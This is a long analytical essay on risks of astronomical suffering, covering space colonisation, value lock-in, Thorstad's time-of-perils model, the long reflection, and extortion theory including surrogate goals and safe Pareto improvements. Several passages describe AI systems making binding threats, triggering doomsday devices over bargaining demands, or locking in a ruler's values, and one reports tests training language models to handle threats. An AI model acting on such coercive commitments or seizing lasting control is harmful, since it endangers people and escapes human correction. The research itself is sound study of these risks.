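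Cheap substitutes can end a harmful practice such as factory farming, which cheap production created. Open Philanthropy points out that factory farming helped to create the demand for animal products by keeping their prices from rising as fast as wages. Technology could expand a harmful practice for a century before replacing it, and the harm done in the meantime would depend on how large the civilisation had become by the time the substitute arrived.

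### War between colonies

So far the suffering has been a by-product. Phil Torres, a writer on existential risk, argued in the journal *Futures* in 2018 that spreading through space would also lead to deliberate harm, because it would divide humanity into many species that nobody could keep at peace. The argument draws on the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who held that people without a powerful state will fight over resources, for their own safety and for reputation. In Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), John Danaher reconstructs it as follows:

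1. To avoid catastrophic war in space, we would need some authority that could keep the peace among the colonies.
2. Nobody could establish such an authority.
3. So if we colonise space, we can't rule out catastrophic war.

Torres gives three main reasons for the second step. Colonies on different worlds would evolve apart until they no longer understood one another, and this would happen faster if they altered their own biology. They would be too distant to share institutions. They might also develop weapons so destructive that the threat of retaliation no longer kept anyone safe. Trade and democracy may help keep peace between countries on Earth, but Torres sees no guarantee that the colonies would be democracies or have anything to trade.

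The point about distance has some support. Gottlieb cites an estimate, based on the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, that a government can't hold together if messages take more than about three months to arrive. Light reaches Mars in minutes but takes more than four years to reach the nearest star, so a government might be able to cover the solar system but not extend to even the nearest star. Four empires are a small sample, though, and people who lived for thousands of years might tolerate longer delays.

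Even so, being unable to rule out a war doesn't make one likely, and Danaher thinks isolation would make it less likely. Colonies that have different needs, rarely communicate and don't compete for the same resources have little to fight about. A war also wouldn't necessarily cause suffering at cosmic scale. Torres (2018), in a popular version of the argument called *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, concluded that settling space could make humanity's annihilation more likely. A war that killed everyone quickly would be an extinction risk, and it might reduce future suffering. A war would create an s-risk only if it went on for a very long time or the victors kept their victims alive.

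Ćirković (2019) replied to Torres in the same journal with *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He objects that Torres oversimplifies by treating a base on Mars and a colony in another galaxy alike, when most of the effects Torres describes would require delays of millennia or more. He also finds the weapons fanciful. Scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take at least ten million years and as much energy as completely converting the mass of more than 3,000 Suns into energy. An attacker would also face long supply lines and a defender with every advantage, while billions of undefended stars would offer the same resources with less trouble.

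Ćirković's second objection is that Torres neglects what would change once evolution is no longer biological. Humans are aggressive and territorial because natural selection favoured ancestors who were. Digital minds that can copy themselves at will have no genes to pass on and no kin to favour, so he expects them to lose these drives. This seems too quick, since he admits that clashing goals and ideologies can also cause conflict. If some digital minds copy themselves more than others, a new kind of selection could also favour the ones that grab resources. Still, he is right that Torres can't assume that beings so different from us would fight for Hobbes's reasons.

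He also objects that Torres leaves out extraterrestrial life. If humans stay on Earth, another species may take the resources of space instead, and if Torres is right about advanced weapons, Earth would be defenceless against it. How much this matters depends on whether such a species exists and would treat other minds worse than we would.

Ćirković is more convincing about war than about suffering. If defenders have the advantage, as he argues, colonies will rarely invade one another, but they will also be unable to stop or deter cruelty in one another's territory. For this reason, Baumann thinks strong defences may be an even greater concern than strong weapons for s-risks. Danaher expects indifference to distant neighbours to keep the peace, but it would also let such cruelty continue.

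Torres similarly argues that with so many beings in space, someone would run simulations full of suffering. Suppose each of 1,000 independent colonies has a 1% chance of doing so. At least one almost certainly will, but the expected number is only ten. If a single government ruled all 1,000 and had a 1% chance of ordering the simulations everywhere, the expected number would also be ten. Dividing a civilisation into independent colonies therefore makes some suffering much more likely, but it doesn't raise the expected amount unless independent colonies are individually more likely to be cruel or careless than a single government would be. Ćirković objects that Torres ignores the good that simulations might do, which is a fair point for most people but carries little weight on a strict suffering-focused view.

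### How fast suffering per unit of resources must fall

The view holds only if suffering per unit of resources (b + d) falls more slowly, in proportion, than resources (R) grow, whether the suffering comes from indifference or cruelty. If resources grow by 3% a year and suffering per unit falls by 2%, the suffering the civilisation causes grows by nearly 1% a year and doubles in about 74 years. If suffering per unit falls by 4% instead, the total shrinks by about 1% a year. The increase must also be larger than any benefit from attracting fewer threats and preventing more suffering elsewhere.

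Part of the increase would come simply from a larger population. Gottlieb doesn't think this should count as a catastrophe, because nearly every life contains some suffering, so a larger population of people with good lives will suffer more in total. He would reserve the term for futures in which lives are on the whole vastly worse than they would otherwise have been. By that standard, a rise in R isn't enough, and b + d would have to stay high or increase. Someone with a strict suffering-focused view would reply that the extra suffering is just as bad for those who experience it, however many others are happy.

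The speed of light limits how fast a civilisation's resources can grow, which favours the optimists. A civilisation that spreads in all directions at a steady speed controls a volume that grows with the cube of time. Once its technology is mature, its resources can't grow much faster than that, which is about 0.3% a year after 1,000 years of expansion and 0.0003% a year after a million. If suffering per unit of resources fell by 0.1% a year, total suffering would peak after about 3,000 years and then decline.

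Suffering per unit of volume would have to keep falling to stop the total from growing as a civilisation expands. If it settles at any level above zero, the total rises eightfold every time the age of the expansion doubles. This could happen because some useful processes can't work without suffering, because the civilisation's values stop changing, or because some colonies remain beyond the reach of anyone who objects. The view that power increases the risk is therefore most plausible for a civilisation that greatly reduces suffering per unit of volume as it grows but never eliminates it.

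## The view that the danger lies between power and wisdom

Suffering per unit of resources could also stop falling because a civilisation fixes its values too early, when it is powerful enough to make them permanent but not wise enough to choose them well. On this third view, young civilisations can't do much harm and fully mature ones know how to avoid it, so most of the risk lies in between.

The idea comes from writers whose main worry was extinction. In *Pale Blue Dot*, Sagan (1994) imagined intelligent creatures on many planets discovering science, which lets them save and take lives on a scale they never could before. Some of their civilisations set limits on what anyone may do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. He thought our new powers require "a degree of consideration and foresight that has never before been asked of us". The philosopher Derek Parfit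 (2011) wrote in *On What Matters* that if people act wisely over the next few centuries, humanity "will survive its most dangerous and decisive period". Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, blames the gap between power and wisdom most directly, writing that humanity's wisdom "has grown only falteringly, if at all, and lags dangerously behind".

Sagan gives two examples of how long the lag can be. Chemists invented CFCs in the 1920s and 1930s, but nobody discovered that they attack the ozone layer until 1974. Nuclear weapons date from 1945, but nobody understood what a nuclear war would do to the whole planet until 1983. In both cases people took about four decades to understand the danger, and they began to act on it within another fifteen years or so. That record is fairly encouraging about dangers that threaten the people who cause them, but we can infer much less from it about suffering that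 falls on others.

MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, argues against Parfit's claim that our own time is so special, and Sagan himself put the chance that a random moment in Earth's history would fall in these few centuries at less than 1 in 10 million. But the third view requires only that civilisations usually pass through an interval between power and wisdom, whether or not we are in one now.

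### What lock-in adds

A short dangerous period can't by itself cause suffering at cosmic scale, because the civilisation is still small. In the earlier example, a civilisation that grew a millionfold and became a thousand times gentler did a thousand times more harm than when it was young. A few early centuries hardly affect the total harm unless they determine what happens afterwards.

An argument about extinction therefore becomes an argument about s-risk only if it also involves lock-in, which makes some state of affairs or set of values practically impossible to change. Ord's subject is the permanent destruction of humanity's potential, which includes both extinction and getting "locked into a failed world with no way back". But many failed worlds would not be s-risks. A dictatorship that kept everyone on Earth forever would destroy most of what Ord hopes for, but cause far less suffering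 than the definition of an s-risk requires. To be an s-risk, the locked-in state must also contain severe suffering and either spread or control a great deal of computation.

So far, bad regimes have ended because rulers died, soldiers refused orders or rival states overtook them. Advanced technology might remove all of these limits. A ruler might live indefinitely, or leave power to an AI system with the same goals, and machines that follow every order might replace soldiers. Distance could also make a mistake permanent. If a civilisation sends out self-copying probes at close to the speed of light and then regrets it, nothing it sends later can catch them. These possibilities are speculative, and nobody can say how likely they are.

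Lock-in also changes the third view's prediction that suffering peaks in the middle and then falls as wisdom catches up. With lock-in, the chance of making a permanent mistake peaks in the middle, but the resulting suffering may keep growing for as long as the civilisation does.

The two kinds of danger can also require opposite remedies. Sagan wanted people to settle other worlds because a disaster on one would spare the rest, and he thought more varied values among the settlements would make the species safer. In a later volume of his book, Parfit (2017) wrote that our descendants could end the risks to humanity's survival by spreading through the galaxy. But spreading also gives s-risk its cosmic scale, and more varied values raise the chance that some settlement will be cruel.

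### Thorstad's model

The claim that the danger will soon end matters a great deal even if extinction is the only concern. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad shows why, using a model he takes from Ord and calls the Simple Model. He assumes that each century humanity survives has the same value, v, and that each century carries the same chance of extinction, r.

Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future, V, is therefore

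V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + …

Multiplying both sides by (1 − r) gives the same series without its first term. Subtracting that from the original leaves rV = v(1 − r), so

**V = v(1 − r)/r**

If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth only four times as much as one century, but if the risk is 0.1%, it is worth 999 times as much.

If someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks unchanged, the chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v/r, because it secures this century's value, v, and a future worth v(1 − r)/r. The gain is (f × r) × (v/r), which equals f × v.

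Halving this century's risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. Halving a 20% risk adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 5v, while halving a 2% risk adds 1 point to the chance of a future worth 50v. Both gains are worth v/2, or half the value of one century. Even removing this century's risk completely is worth only v. High risk makes survival less likely but also less valuable, because another disaster will probably follow.

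Thorstad gets a different result for a time of perils, in which the risk is 20% per century for a limited number of centuries and then drops. If the period lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.1% per century, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries of human life instead of a tenth of a century. If the period lasts fifty centuries, the value falls back to about a tenth of a century, because humanity almost certainly won't survive that long. The case for the overwhelming importance of preventing extinction therefore depends on the risk being high now, falling soon and staying very low afterwards.

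### Whether wisdom will catch up

Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom will cut the risk from 20% to 0.1%, a two-hundredfold reduction. He quotes Sagan's remark that we have become powerful "without becoming commensurately wise" and complains that neither Sagan nor Ord explains much about what wisdom is, why it should grow quickly, or how it would reduce the risk so much. The trends optimists mention, such as less prejudice and more familiarity with thinking about global risks, seem far too modest to have that effect. People think the risk is high because technology has become so destructive, and future technology will presumably be more destructive still.

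Thorstad examines two of the virtues that Ord hopes humanity will acquire, unity and patience. A united humanity would care about everyone's safety instead of one nation's. But a government that rules 5% of the world's people would have only twenty times as many to protect if it ruled everyone, so preventing extinction would become at most twenty times as important to it. For China and India, which each have more than 15%, the factor would be less than seven. Patience would lead governments to protect people in the distant future, and some countries have appointed commissioners to speak for them. Thorstad suspects that voters would reject any government much more patient than they are.

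The argument about unity seems weaker than he suggests. The factor of twenty limits how much more a government would have at stake, not how far the risk would fall. Two rival states might each keep a weapon that could kill everyone, purely out of fear of the other. If they united, the new government would have only about twice as many people to protect, but it would no longer have any reason to keep the weapons. Unity could in principle remove the dangers that exist only because of rivalry.

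Reducing risk now could also be valuable even if the danger probably won't end. On Thorstad's figures, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries if the perils last two centuries and the later risk is 0.01%. If there is only a one in ten chance that those conditions hold, the reduction is still worth about 16 centuries. His critique shows that nobody has made a good case for a time of perils, but not that the chance of one is negligible.

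Another reply is that Thorstad leaves out the most popular reason for expecting the danger to end. He mentions in a footnote that advanced AI might put civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks, but sets the possibility aside as too large a subject for one paper. Some readers who commented on Harris's summary of the paper found this unsatisfactory, and one said AI was the main reason most people believe in a time of perils. Another defended the omission, saying a paper should be about one thing. Control by a single entity could either lower or raise s-risk, because an entity able to end the danger of extinction could also make its own values permanent, which might be the lock-in that the third view warns about.

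The danger might also end because people get richer, even if they become no wiser. In the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner's model, extinction risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. As people grow wealthy, further consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they move workers and research into safety. The risk therefore rises at first and then falls. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments, but objects that new technology causes most of the risk, not consumption, and that the model assumes society divides its resources in the best possible way. The argument is also weaker when the danger is suffering, because people will pay to avoid their own deaths but have no comparable reason to pay for the safety of simulated minds or animals unless they care about them.

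### The same model for suffering

The model can be adapted to suffering by replacing extinction with lock-in. This reference's own illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose a civilisation has a 1% chance each century of locking in a future full of suffering. The chance that it has done so after n centuries is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 3% after three centuries and 63% after a hundred. The table compares this with two cases in which the danger declines.

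| Chance of lock-in per century | After 3 centuries | After 100 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 3% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1% for three centuries, then 0.01% | 3% | 4% | 64% |
| 1% at first, then half as much each century | 1.7% | 2% | 2% |

Even a very low risk adds up if it lasts long enough. For a civilisation that might survive for millions of years, the danger must disappear or keep shrinking, so wisdom that only brings it down to a low level isn't enough.

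Thorstad's result also applies to lock-in. Suppose every century after lock-in contains an amount of suffering s. If the danger never ends, reducing this century's chance of lock-in by a fraction f prevents only f × s on average, because it only delays an inevitable lock-in. But suppose the danger ends after three centuries and the locked-in state would last a million centuries. Cutting this century's chance from 1% to 0.9% then prevents about 980 centuries' worth of suffering on average, compared with a tenth of a century's worth if the danger is permanent. The case for reducing s-risk by preventing lock-in therefore depends on the danger ending just as much as the case for preventing extinction does.

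The danger could end with a lock-in of good values. Suppose each century carries a 3% chance of a permanent commitment to preventing suffering, alongside the 1% chance of a terrible one. The civilisation will eventually make one of the two commitments, and the chance that it makes the terrible one is 1 in 4, however long it takes. Slowing everything down equally would not change that chance. Lowering it requires making the terrible commitment less likely relative to the good one.

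### When it helps to stay young

The kind of risk a civilisation faces determines whether it should hurry through the interval between power and wisdom or wait before entering it. *State vs. step risk* explains a distinction that seems to originate with Nick Bostrom. A state risk comes from being in a particular state and grows with the time spent there, like the risk of living below a volcano. A step risk comes from moving to a new state, like the risk of an operation. Waiting a month for surgery doesn't make the operation itself riskier, and may make it safer if the surgeon practises in the meantime.

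The chance that a tyrant will use existing technology to seize permanent control is a state risk, since every decade brings another opportunity. Creating the first AI system able to take over, or launching the first probes to other stars, is mainly a step risk. Ord seems to have something like a dangerous crossing in mind. He told the Los Angeles Review of Books that he thinks of the precipice as a uniquely dangerous span of humanity's journey, not as a cliff that humanity can and should pull back from.

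A civilisation benefits from staying young if waiting lowers the risk of the step by more than it adds in state risk. Suppose the step carries a 10% chance of a terrible lock-in if people take it now, and each decade of preparation cuts that chance by a tenth of its current value. Suppose also that each decade of waiting carries a 0.2% chance of a terrible lock-in from some other cause. Total risk is then lowest if the civilisation waits about 160 years, at about 5%, half the risk of taking the step at once. After that, each decade adds more risk than it removes, and waiting much longer than 500 years is riskier than not waiting at all.

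The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that every proposal for delay assumes people will use the time to prepare. If preparation does nothing, every decade of waiting makes things worse. Waiting also makes things worse if it holds back wisdom as much as power. The most helpful delay would slow only the technologies that make lock-in possible, while research and moral argument continue.

### A long reflection

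Some philosophers want to delay the irreversible expansion into space. *Quotes about the long reflection* includes a passage in which the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford describes a period, perhaps lasting many thousands of years, when humanity would work out what is ultimately valuable before deciding whether to try to spread to the stars. Suggested lengths range from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's million years.

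The proposal clearly makes sense for reducing s-risk if longer reflection makes people care more about suffering. A civilisation that is unsure whether its simulations can suffer should find out before it builds them around a billion stars. Even a thousand-year delay is short compared with a mistake that would last for millions of years.

But the long reflection comes rather late to deal with most of the dangerous interval. Its supporters usually place it after humanity has reduced existential risk to an acceptable level, so someone must already have stopped the tyrants and the reckless AI projects. The forum entry *Long reflection* also reports a doubt about whether it makes sense to divide the future into a safety stage followed by a reflection stage.

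The main objection to the ban is that somebody would have to enforce it. Suppose 200 groups are able to launch interstellar probes, and each has a 0.1% chance per century of defying the ban. The chance that at least one defies it is 18% in the first century and 86% over ten. A reliable ban therefore needs an authority that can watch everyone who might build a probe and stop them, century after century. Such an authority would be powerful enough that it could lock in its own values. Sagan saw the same problem in a different proposal, which was to restrict technology to avoid disaster. He wrote that a society so controlled must give great power to the elite that does the controlling, "inviting flagrant abuse and eventual rebellion".

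The economist Robin Hanson (2021) calls the long reflection "spectacularly bad" in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*. A commenter in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* replies that the disagreement is really about values, because Hanson doesn't especially want the future to be good by present human standards. That may explain his attitude, but the objection about enforcement should still trouble anyone who wants to avoid a permanent dictatorship. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that restrictions on physical progress could undermine people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress, which would defeat the purpose of the reflection.

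A narrower version seems more defensible. The authority could forbid only the few steps that nobody can reverse, such as launching self-copying probes or capsules that seed life, and leave science, politics and settlement within the solar system alone. It would still need effective inspections, but not control over how people live or think.

### Keeping malevolent people from power

A different proposal concerns the people who might control a civilisation during the interval. David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argued in 2020 for making it a priority to keep power from people with strongly malevolent traits, by which they mean psychopathy, narcissism, sadism and a readiness to manipulate others. Their suggestions include research into hard-to-fake tests for these traits, and political institutions that make it harder for such people to gain power.

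History gives some reason to worry. In his speech *50th re-dedication of the Eternal Light Peace Memorial*, Sagan took Hitler and Stalin as proof that "madmen can seize the reins of power" in modern industrial states. Stalin died in 1953, and his successors soon released many prisoners from his camps. A similar ruler who came to power during the interval might not die, or might leave behind machines that kept carrying out his wishes. The harm he could do would then depend on all the resources his civilisation later acquired.

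The main objection to screening is that it would be inaccurate and easy to abuse. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 candidates for high office are malevolent, and a test catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will flag 9 malevolent candidates and about 50 harmless ones, so roughly five out of six of those it excludes will be harmless. The test works better if malevolent people are much more common among those who seek power, as Althaus and Baumann suspect. But whoever runs it can decide who may govern, which gives skilled manipulators a strong reason to seek control of it.

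Limits on power avoid this difficulty because they don't require anyone to judge a ruler's character. Fixed terms, independent courts and divided control of the most dangerous technologies restrain both a sadist whom no test has identified and a well-meaning ruler who is wrong about which beings can suffer. But these limits depend on other people being able to refuse orders, and a ruler with obedient machines would no longer have to fear refusal.

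## Whether mature civilisations can make threats unprofitable

A civilisation could come through the dangerous interval with good values and still attract threats, because it would hate suffering and have many resources. So maturity reduces the risk only if a mature civilisation can make threats against it unprofitable, and those who might threaten it know this.

### How extortion differs from trade

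Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* starts with a simple case. Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. If Bob pays, both end up better off than if she presses the button. A buyer and a seller haggling over a price also both do better if they reach an agreement.

The difference is what would happen by default. A buyer who walks away merely goes without the goods, but Bob would have been better off if Alice had never approached him. Baumann therefore defines extortion as threatening to make someone worse off than he would be by default unless he hands something over. He concedes that the default can be hard to identify. A law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency is technically extortion against a complete egoist, yet most people benefit from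 it. Two civilisations could easily disagree about whether a demand for a share of some star's energy is extortion or a fair claim, so one that refuses all extortion may fight over demands that its neighbours consider reasonable.

Extortion also differs from trade in that paying attracts more threats rather than more sellers. Giving in to a demand for $1,000 may therefore cost the target far more than $1,000 in the long run.

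Baumann thinks extortion works well only if the threatener has much to gain and little to lose, the target would save little by refusing but risk a lot, and the threat would hurt the target far more than the threatener. A civilisation that hates suffering is very vulnerable to such lopsided threats. A threatener indifferent to suffering loses only the resources it uses to create it, while the target may consider that suffering worse than losing a whole star system.

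### When a threat pays

A simple model, offered only as an illustration with invented numbers, helps to show what a target must do to deter threats. Suppose a threatener has committed itself to carrying out its threat if the target refuses. It gains g if the target concedes and pays c to carry out the threat if the target refuses. If targets concede with probability q, the threatener's average gain is

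**q × g − (1 − q) × c**

Alice's threat has a positive expected payoff when q, the probability that Bob concedes, is greater than c/(g + c), where g is her gain if he concedes and c is her loss if he refuses. If g is $1,000 and c is $500, the threshold is one third. If g is 10 times c, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%.

| Chance that a target concedes | Threatener's average gain | Executed threats per 100 targets |
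|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 0 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 50 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 80 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 90 |
| 9% | −0.01 | 0 |
| 0% | −1 | 0 |

As targets concede less often, threateners carry out more of their threats. When the concession rate is just above the threshold, ten targets in eleven refuse and have the threat carried out against them. Below the threshold, the threats stop. Partial wisdom can therefore be worse than none, because a civilisation that refuses most threats, but too few to deter them, brings about more executed threats than one that always gives in. However, giving in hands resources to extortionists, who may use them to cause suffering or to threaten others.

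In reality the change would be less sudden, because some threateners stand to gain more than others. One that could gain 100 instead of 10 would profit from threats if targets conceded more than 1% of the time. A mature civilisation has more to give up than a young one, so it must refuse more reliably.

Reliable refusal may not make threats unprofitable if threateners can't tell which civilisations will refuse. Suppose 100 civilisations look alike from outside, but 90 always refuse and 10 always concede. If a threatener gains 10 units from each concession and loses 1 unit by carrying out each threat, threatening all 100 gains it 100 units and loses it 90. All the threats it carries out are against wise civilisations that would never have conceded. If it could recognise the ten that concede, it would threaten only them and carry out no threats. If it still couldn't recognise them but one of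 the ten learned to refuse, it would gain 90 units and lose 91, so threatening everyone would be unprofitable.

This complicates the 2017 argument about young civilisations. In the example, the unwise supply the incentive for threats, but in the suffering balance T rises for the wise.

A civilisation that is young in every sense would be easy to recognise, however, because it would be poor. If it had only 0.1 to give up, and the threatener still lost 1 by carrying out the threat, the threatener would gain on average only if the civilisation conceded more than 91% of the time. Wise civilisations are in more danger from those that are equally rich but give in, which is another reason to worry about the period when a civilisation has power but not yet wisdom.

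### Refusing every threat

A firm policy of refusal brings q below the threshold for every threatener that believes in the policy. Baumann gives the example of the G8 countries, which agreed not to pay terrorists ransom for hostages, though he reports that only the US and the UK have kept to the agreement. Announcing such a policy publicly makes it more credible, because a government that then pays loses face as well as money.

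A target can also make threats less profitable by committing to retaliate. Suppose Bob has his own button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. Carrying out her threat would now cost Alice $2,500, so making it pays only if Bob concedes more than 71% of the time. But if she presses anyway, he loses $11,000 instead of $10,000. A civilisation that hates suffering would need a way to retaliate that didn't create any, and its neighbours might not be able to tell its preparations from plans for extortion.

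Refusing to give in deters only a threatener that expects the refusal and hasn't already committed to the threat. Intelligence doesn't settle which side will prevail. Baumann considers two agents that can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly. The threatener might foresee a refusal and give up, but it seems just as plausible that the target would foresee a determined threatener and give in. An agent that predicts badly may even have an advantage, because it can commit first and leave the better predictor to adapt.

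Each side therefore has a reason to commit itself before the other does, and both can lose from the resulting race. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AI systems that each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource. If commitments take time to verify, both systems may make theirs before learning of the other's, and the demands then add up to 120%. A promise to back down if the demands clash wouldn't necessarily help, because the other side could exploit it by demanding more. News takes years to travel between stars, so two civilisations could commit themselves long before either learned of the other's existence. If one had resolved never to give in and the other always to carry out its threats, the threats would be carried out even though neither side gained from them.

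Maturity might also reduce the number of civilisations willing to make threats. Baumann suggests that an agent whose decisions correlate with others' decisions may refrain from extortion, because choosing to extort makes it more likely that others will extort it. This reasoning depends on the disputed decision theories behind acausal trade, and offers little protection against a civilisation that reasons differently.

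### Surrogate goals

Another approach is to make executed threats harmless instead of preventing them. According to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it "surrogate goals" in a blog post the following year.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with a business dispute. Bob lets an AI agent make some of his decisions, and Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can instruct his agent to care just as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 as about stopping the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead and be just as likely to get her way. If the agent refuses and she burns it, Bob loses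 nothing.

A civilisation that hates suffering could deflect threats by adopting a surrogate goal, which is an added dislike of something harmless. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the example of a dislike of platinum spheres 42.82 cm across, which are so rare that the dislike wouldn't affect ordinary decisions. A threatener would then threaten to make spheres instead of minds in pain, and if the civilisation refused, the threatener would at worst make a lot of useless platinum spheres.

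The threatener must believe that the target cares about the spheres as much as it claims. This is hard to prove, because anyone who knows the spheres are harmless will be tempted to refuse demands more often. Threateners would then go back to threatening suffering. The target may have to hand its decisions to agents that really hate the spheres.

The threatener also needs a reason to switch to threatening the surrogate goal, and it has none if both kinds of threat work equally well. DiGiovanni proposes that the target give in to threats against the surrogate as readily as to threats against its real goal, even when the surrogate threats take slightly fewer resources. Oesterheld and colleagues mention another option, which is to give in slightly less often to threats against the real goal. But a threatener that ignores the surrogate goal, perhaps out of incompetence, will then be refused more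 often and carry out more of its threats against the real goal.

Some evidence suggests that AI agents can hold surrogate goals. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and tested whether language models would respond to both in the same way. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked far better than instructing the model to adopt the goal. A three-step method worked about as well as fine-tuning and had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour. In this method, the model checks whether it faces a surrogate threat, translates any such threat into an ordinary one, and responds to the translation in a fresh context that needn't mention surrogate goals. These tests covered only how the target responds. Whether a threatener would trust such an agent enough to change its threats is a harder question.

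Even a perfect surrogate goal leaves q and g unchanged, so the target loses as much to extortion as before. T falls in the suffering balance, but the target has fewer resources left to prevent suffering elsewhere than a civilisation that nobody finds worth threatening.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one example of a safe Pareto improvement, a concept that Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how parties negotiate that leaves each of them at least as well off, no matter how they would have negotiated without it. The parties don't need to agree on what is fair or on who would have won.

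*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each chooses to dare (drive on) or swerve.

| Choices | Original payoffs | Improved payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 each | −2 each |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5 for the one who dares, 1 for the other | 5 and 3 |
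| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |

Each improved payoff is half the original plus 2.5. Because the same rule applies to every outcome, the drivers have the same reasons as before to dare or swerve, so they presumably make the same choices. But neither does worse in any outcome, and a clash harms both much less.

To get these payoffs, the players first commit to turning the outcome of a symbolic game, which has no consequences of its own, into particular actions and payments. They then play the symbolic game. In this example, one player has an extra option, which he would never normally choose, that gives him nothing and the other player 8. If at least one player swerves in the symbolic game, the player with the extra option takes it and they divide the 8. If both dare, they draw lots between swerving and really colliding, with a 5 in 12 chance of collision to make the average payoff −2.

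So the method requires joint commitments that neither side can break, a way to make payments, and something to pay with. Without the extra option, payments between the players can't produce a safe Pareto improvement in this game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tried several methods on 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Allowing payments made safe Pareto improvements much more common and larger than earlier methods did. But payments also tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to adopt, because the players could then haggle over how to divide the gains. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) proved that in some settings even deciding whether a safe Pareto improvement exists is computationally hard.

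In a different version, each side keeps its demands but adds a fallback in case they clash. DiGiovanni imagines one AI system that demands half the influence over a successor's values, and another that demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. With a fallback, they would still fight for control, but without the device. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé study programs that renegotiate this way. They give conditions under which each side would choose such a program and nobody would end up worse off than if they had given in completely.

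The conditions are demanding. Both sides commit independently, and each can verify how the other would have responded to different commitments. Neither expects a party that rejects the arrangement to bargain harder against those who accept it. DiGiovanni hopes to relax some of these assumptions but regards the question as open.

Making conflict less harmful also tempts both sides to demand more, much as insurance can make people careless. In the threat model, if the loss from carrying out a threat falls from 1 to 0.1, the threshold drops from 9% to 1%, so threats become profitable against far more targets. Safe Pareto improvements therefore work as intended only if both sides bargain as though conflict were as harmful as before. For the same reason, burning money must cost Alice as much as the advertisements would have.

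The guarantee covers only the parties to the negotiation, judged by their own values. DiGiovanni suggests that rivals could agree to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. A simulation detailed enough to contain suffering soldiers, as Tomasik fears an AI's battle plans might be, could create the suffering that one side wanted to avoid. That side would have to insist on a cruder simulation, and the other side would have to trust the result.

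### Conceding just rarely enough

A target could also give in at random, with a probability low enough to keep threats unprofitable. The Alignment Forum post *How to Give in to Threats (without incentivizing them)* has this aim. If g is 10 and c is 1, a target that concedes 9% of the time deters a well-informed threatener as effectively as one that always refuses, and if someone threatens it anyway, it has a 9% chance of avoiding the harm. This advantage is much greater when the threatener would lose a lot by carrying out the threat and gain little from a concession. If g is 1 and c is 9, the target can concede 89% of the time without making threats profitable.

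However, the target must know g and c, and the threatener must be able to verify the target's odds of conceding. If g is really 20 instead of 10, the threshold is below 5%, and a target that concedes 9% of the time is in almost the worst position possible, because threats against it are profitable and it refuses 91% of them. A cautious target would leave a wide margin for error, which means refusing nearly always when c is small.

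### Threats among powerful groups

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine powerful groups with different values bargaining over the resources of a technologically advanced society. They think such bargains could do a lot of good, but that threats could undo most of it. For example, a group that doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless a group that does care gives up some of its resources.

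Threats could do great harm even if groups spent very little on carrying them out. Many moral views give bad things more weight than good ones, and some limit how good the future can be but not how bad. It may also take fewer resources to create something terrible than to create enough good to make up for it. Suppose groups spend 99% of their resources on good things and 1% on carrying out threats. If each unit spent on threats does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent on good things does good, the future is slightly worse than nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with the best values may be the least willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

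They doubt that a legal system able to prevent such threats would be both stable and acceptable to everyone. Baumann's analysis suggests some reasons. Agents have an interest in suppressing extortion while they don't know whether they will make threats or receive them, but an agent confident that it will only make threats loses that interest. Others may leave prevention to someone else. A law would also have to define the baseline for measuring harm, and rival groups would disagree about that. MacAskill's summary, Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, says only that threats "might be quite hard to prevent". In the essay, he and Moorhouse acknowledge that they haven't looked into the issue in much depth.

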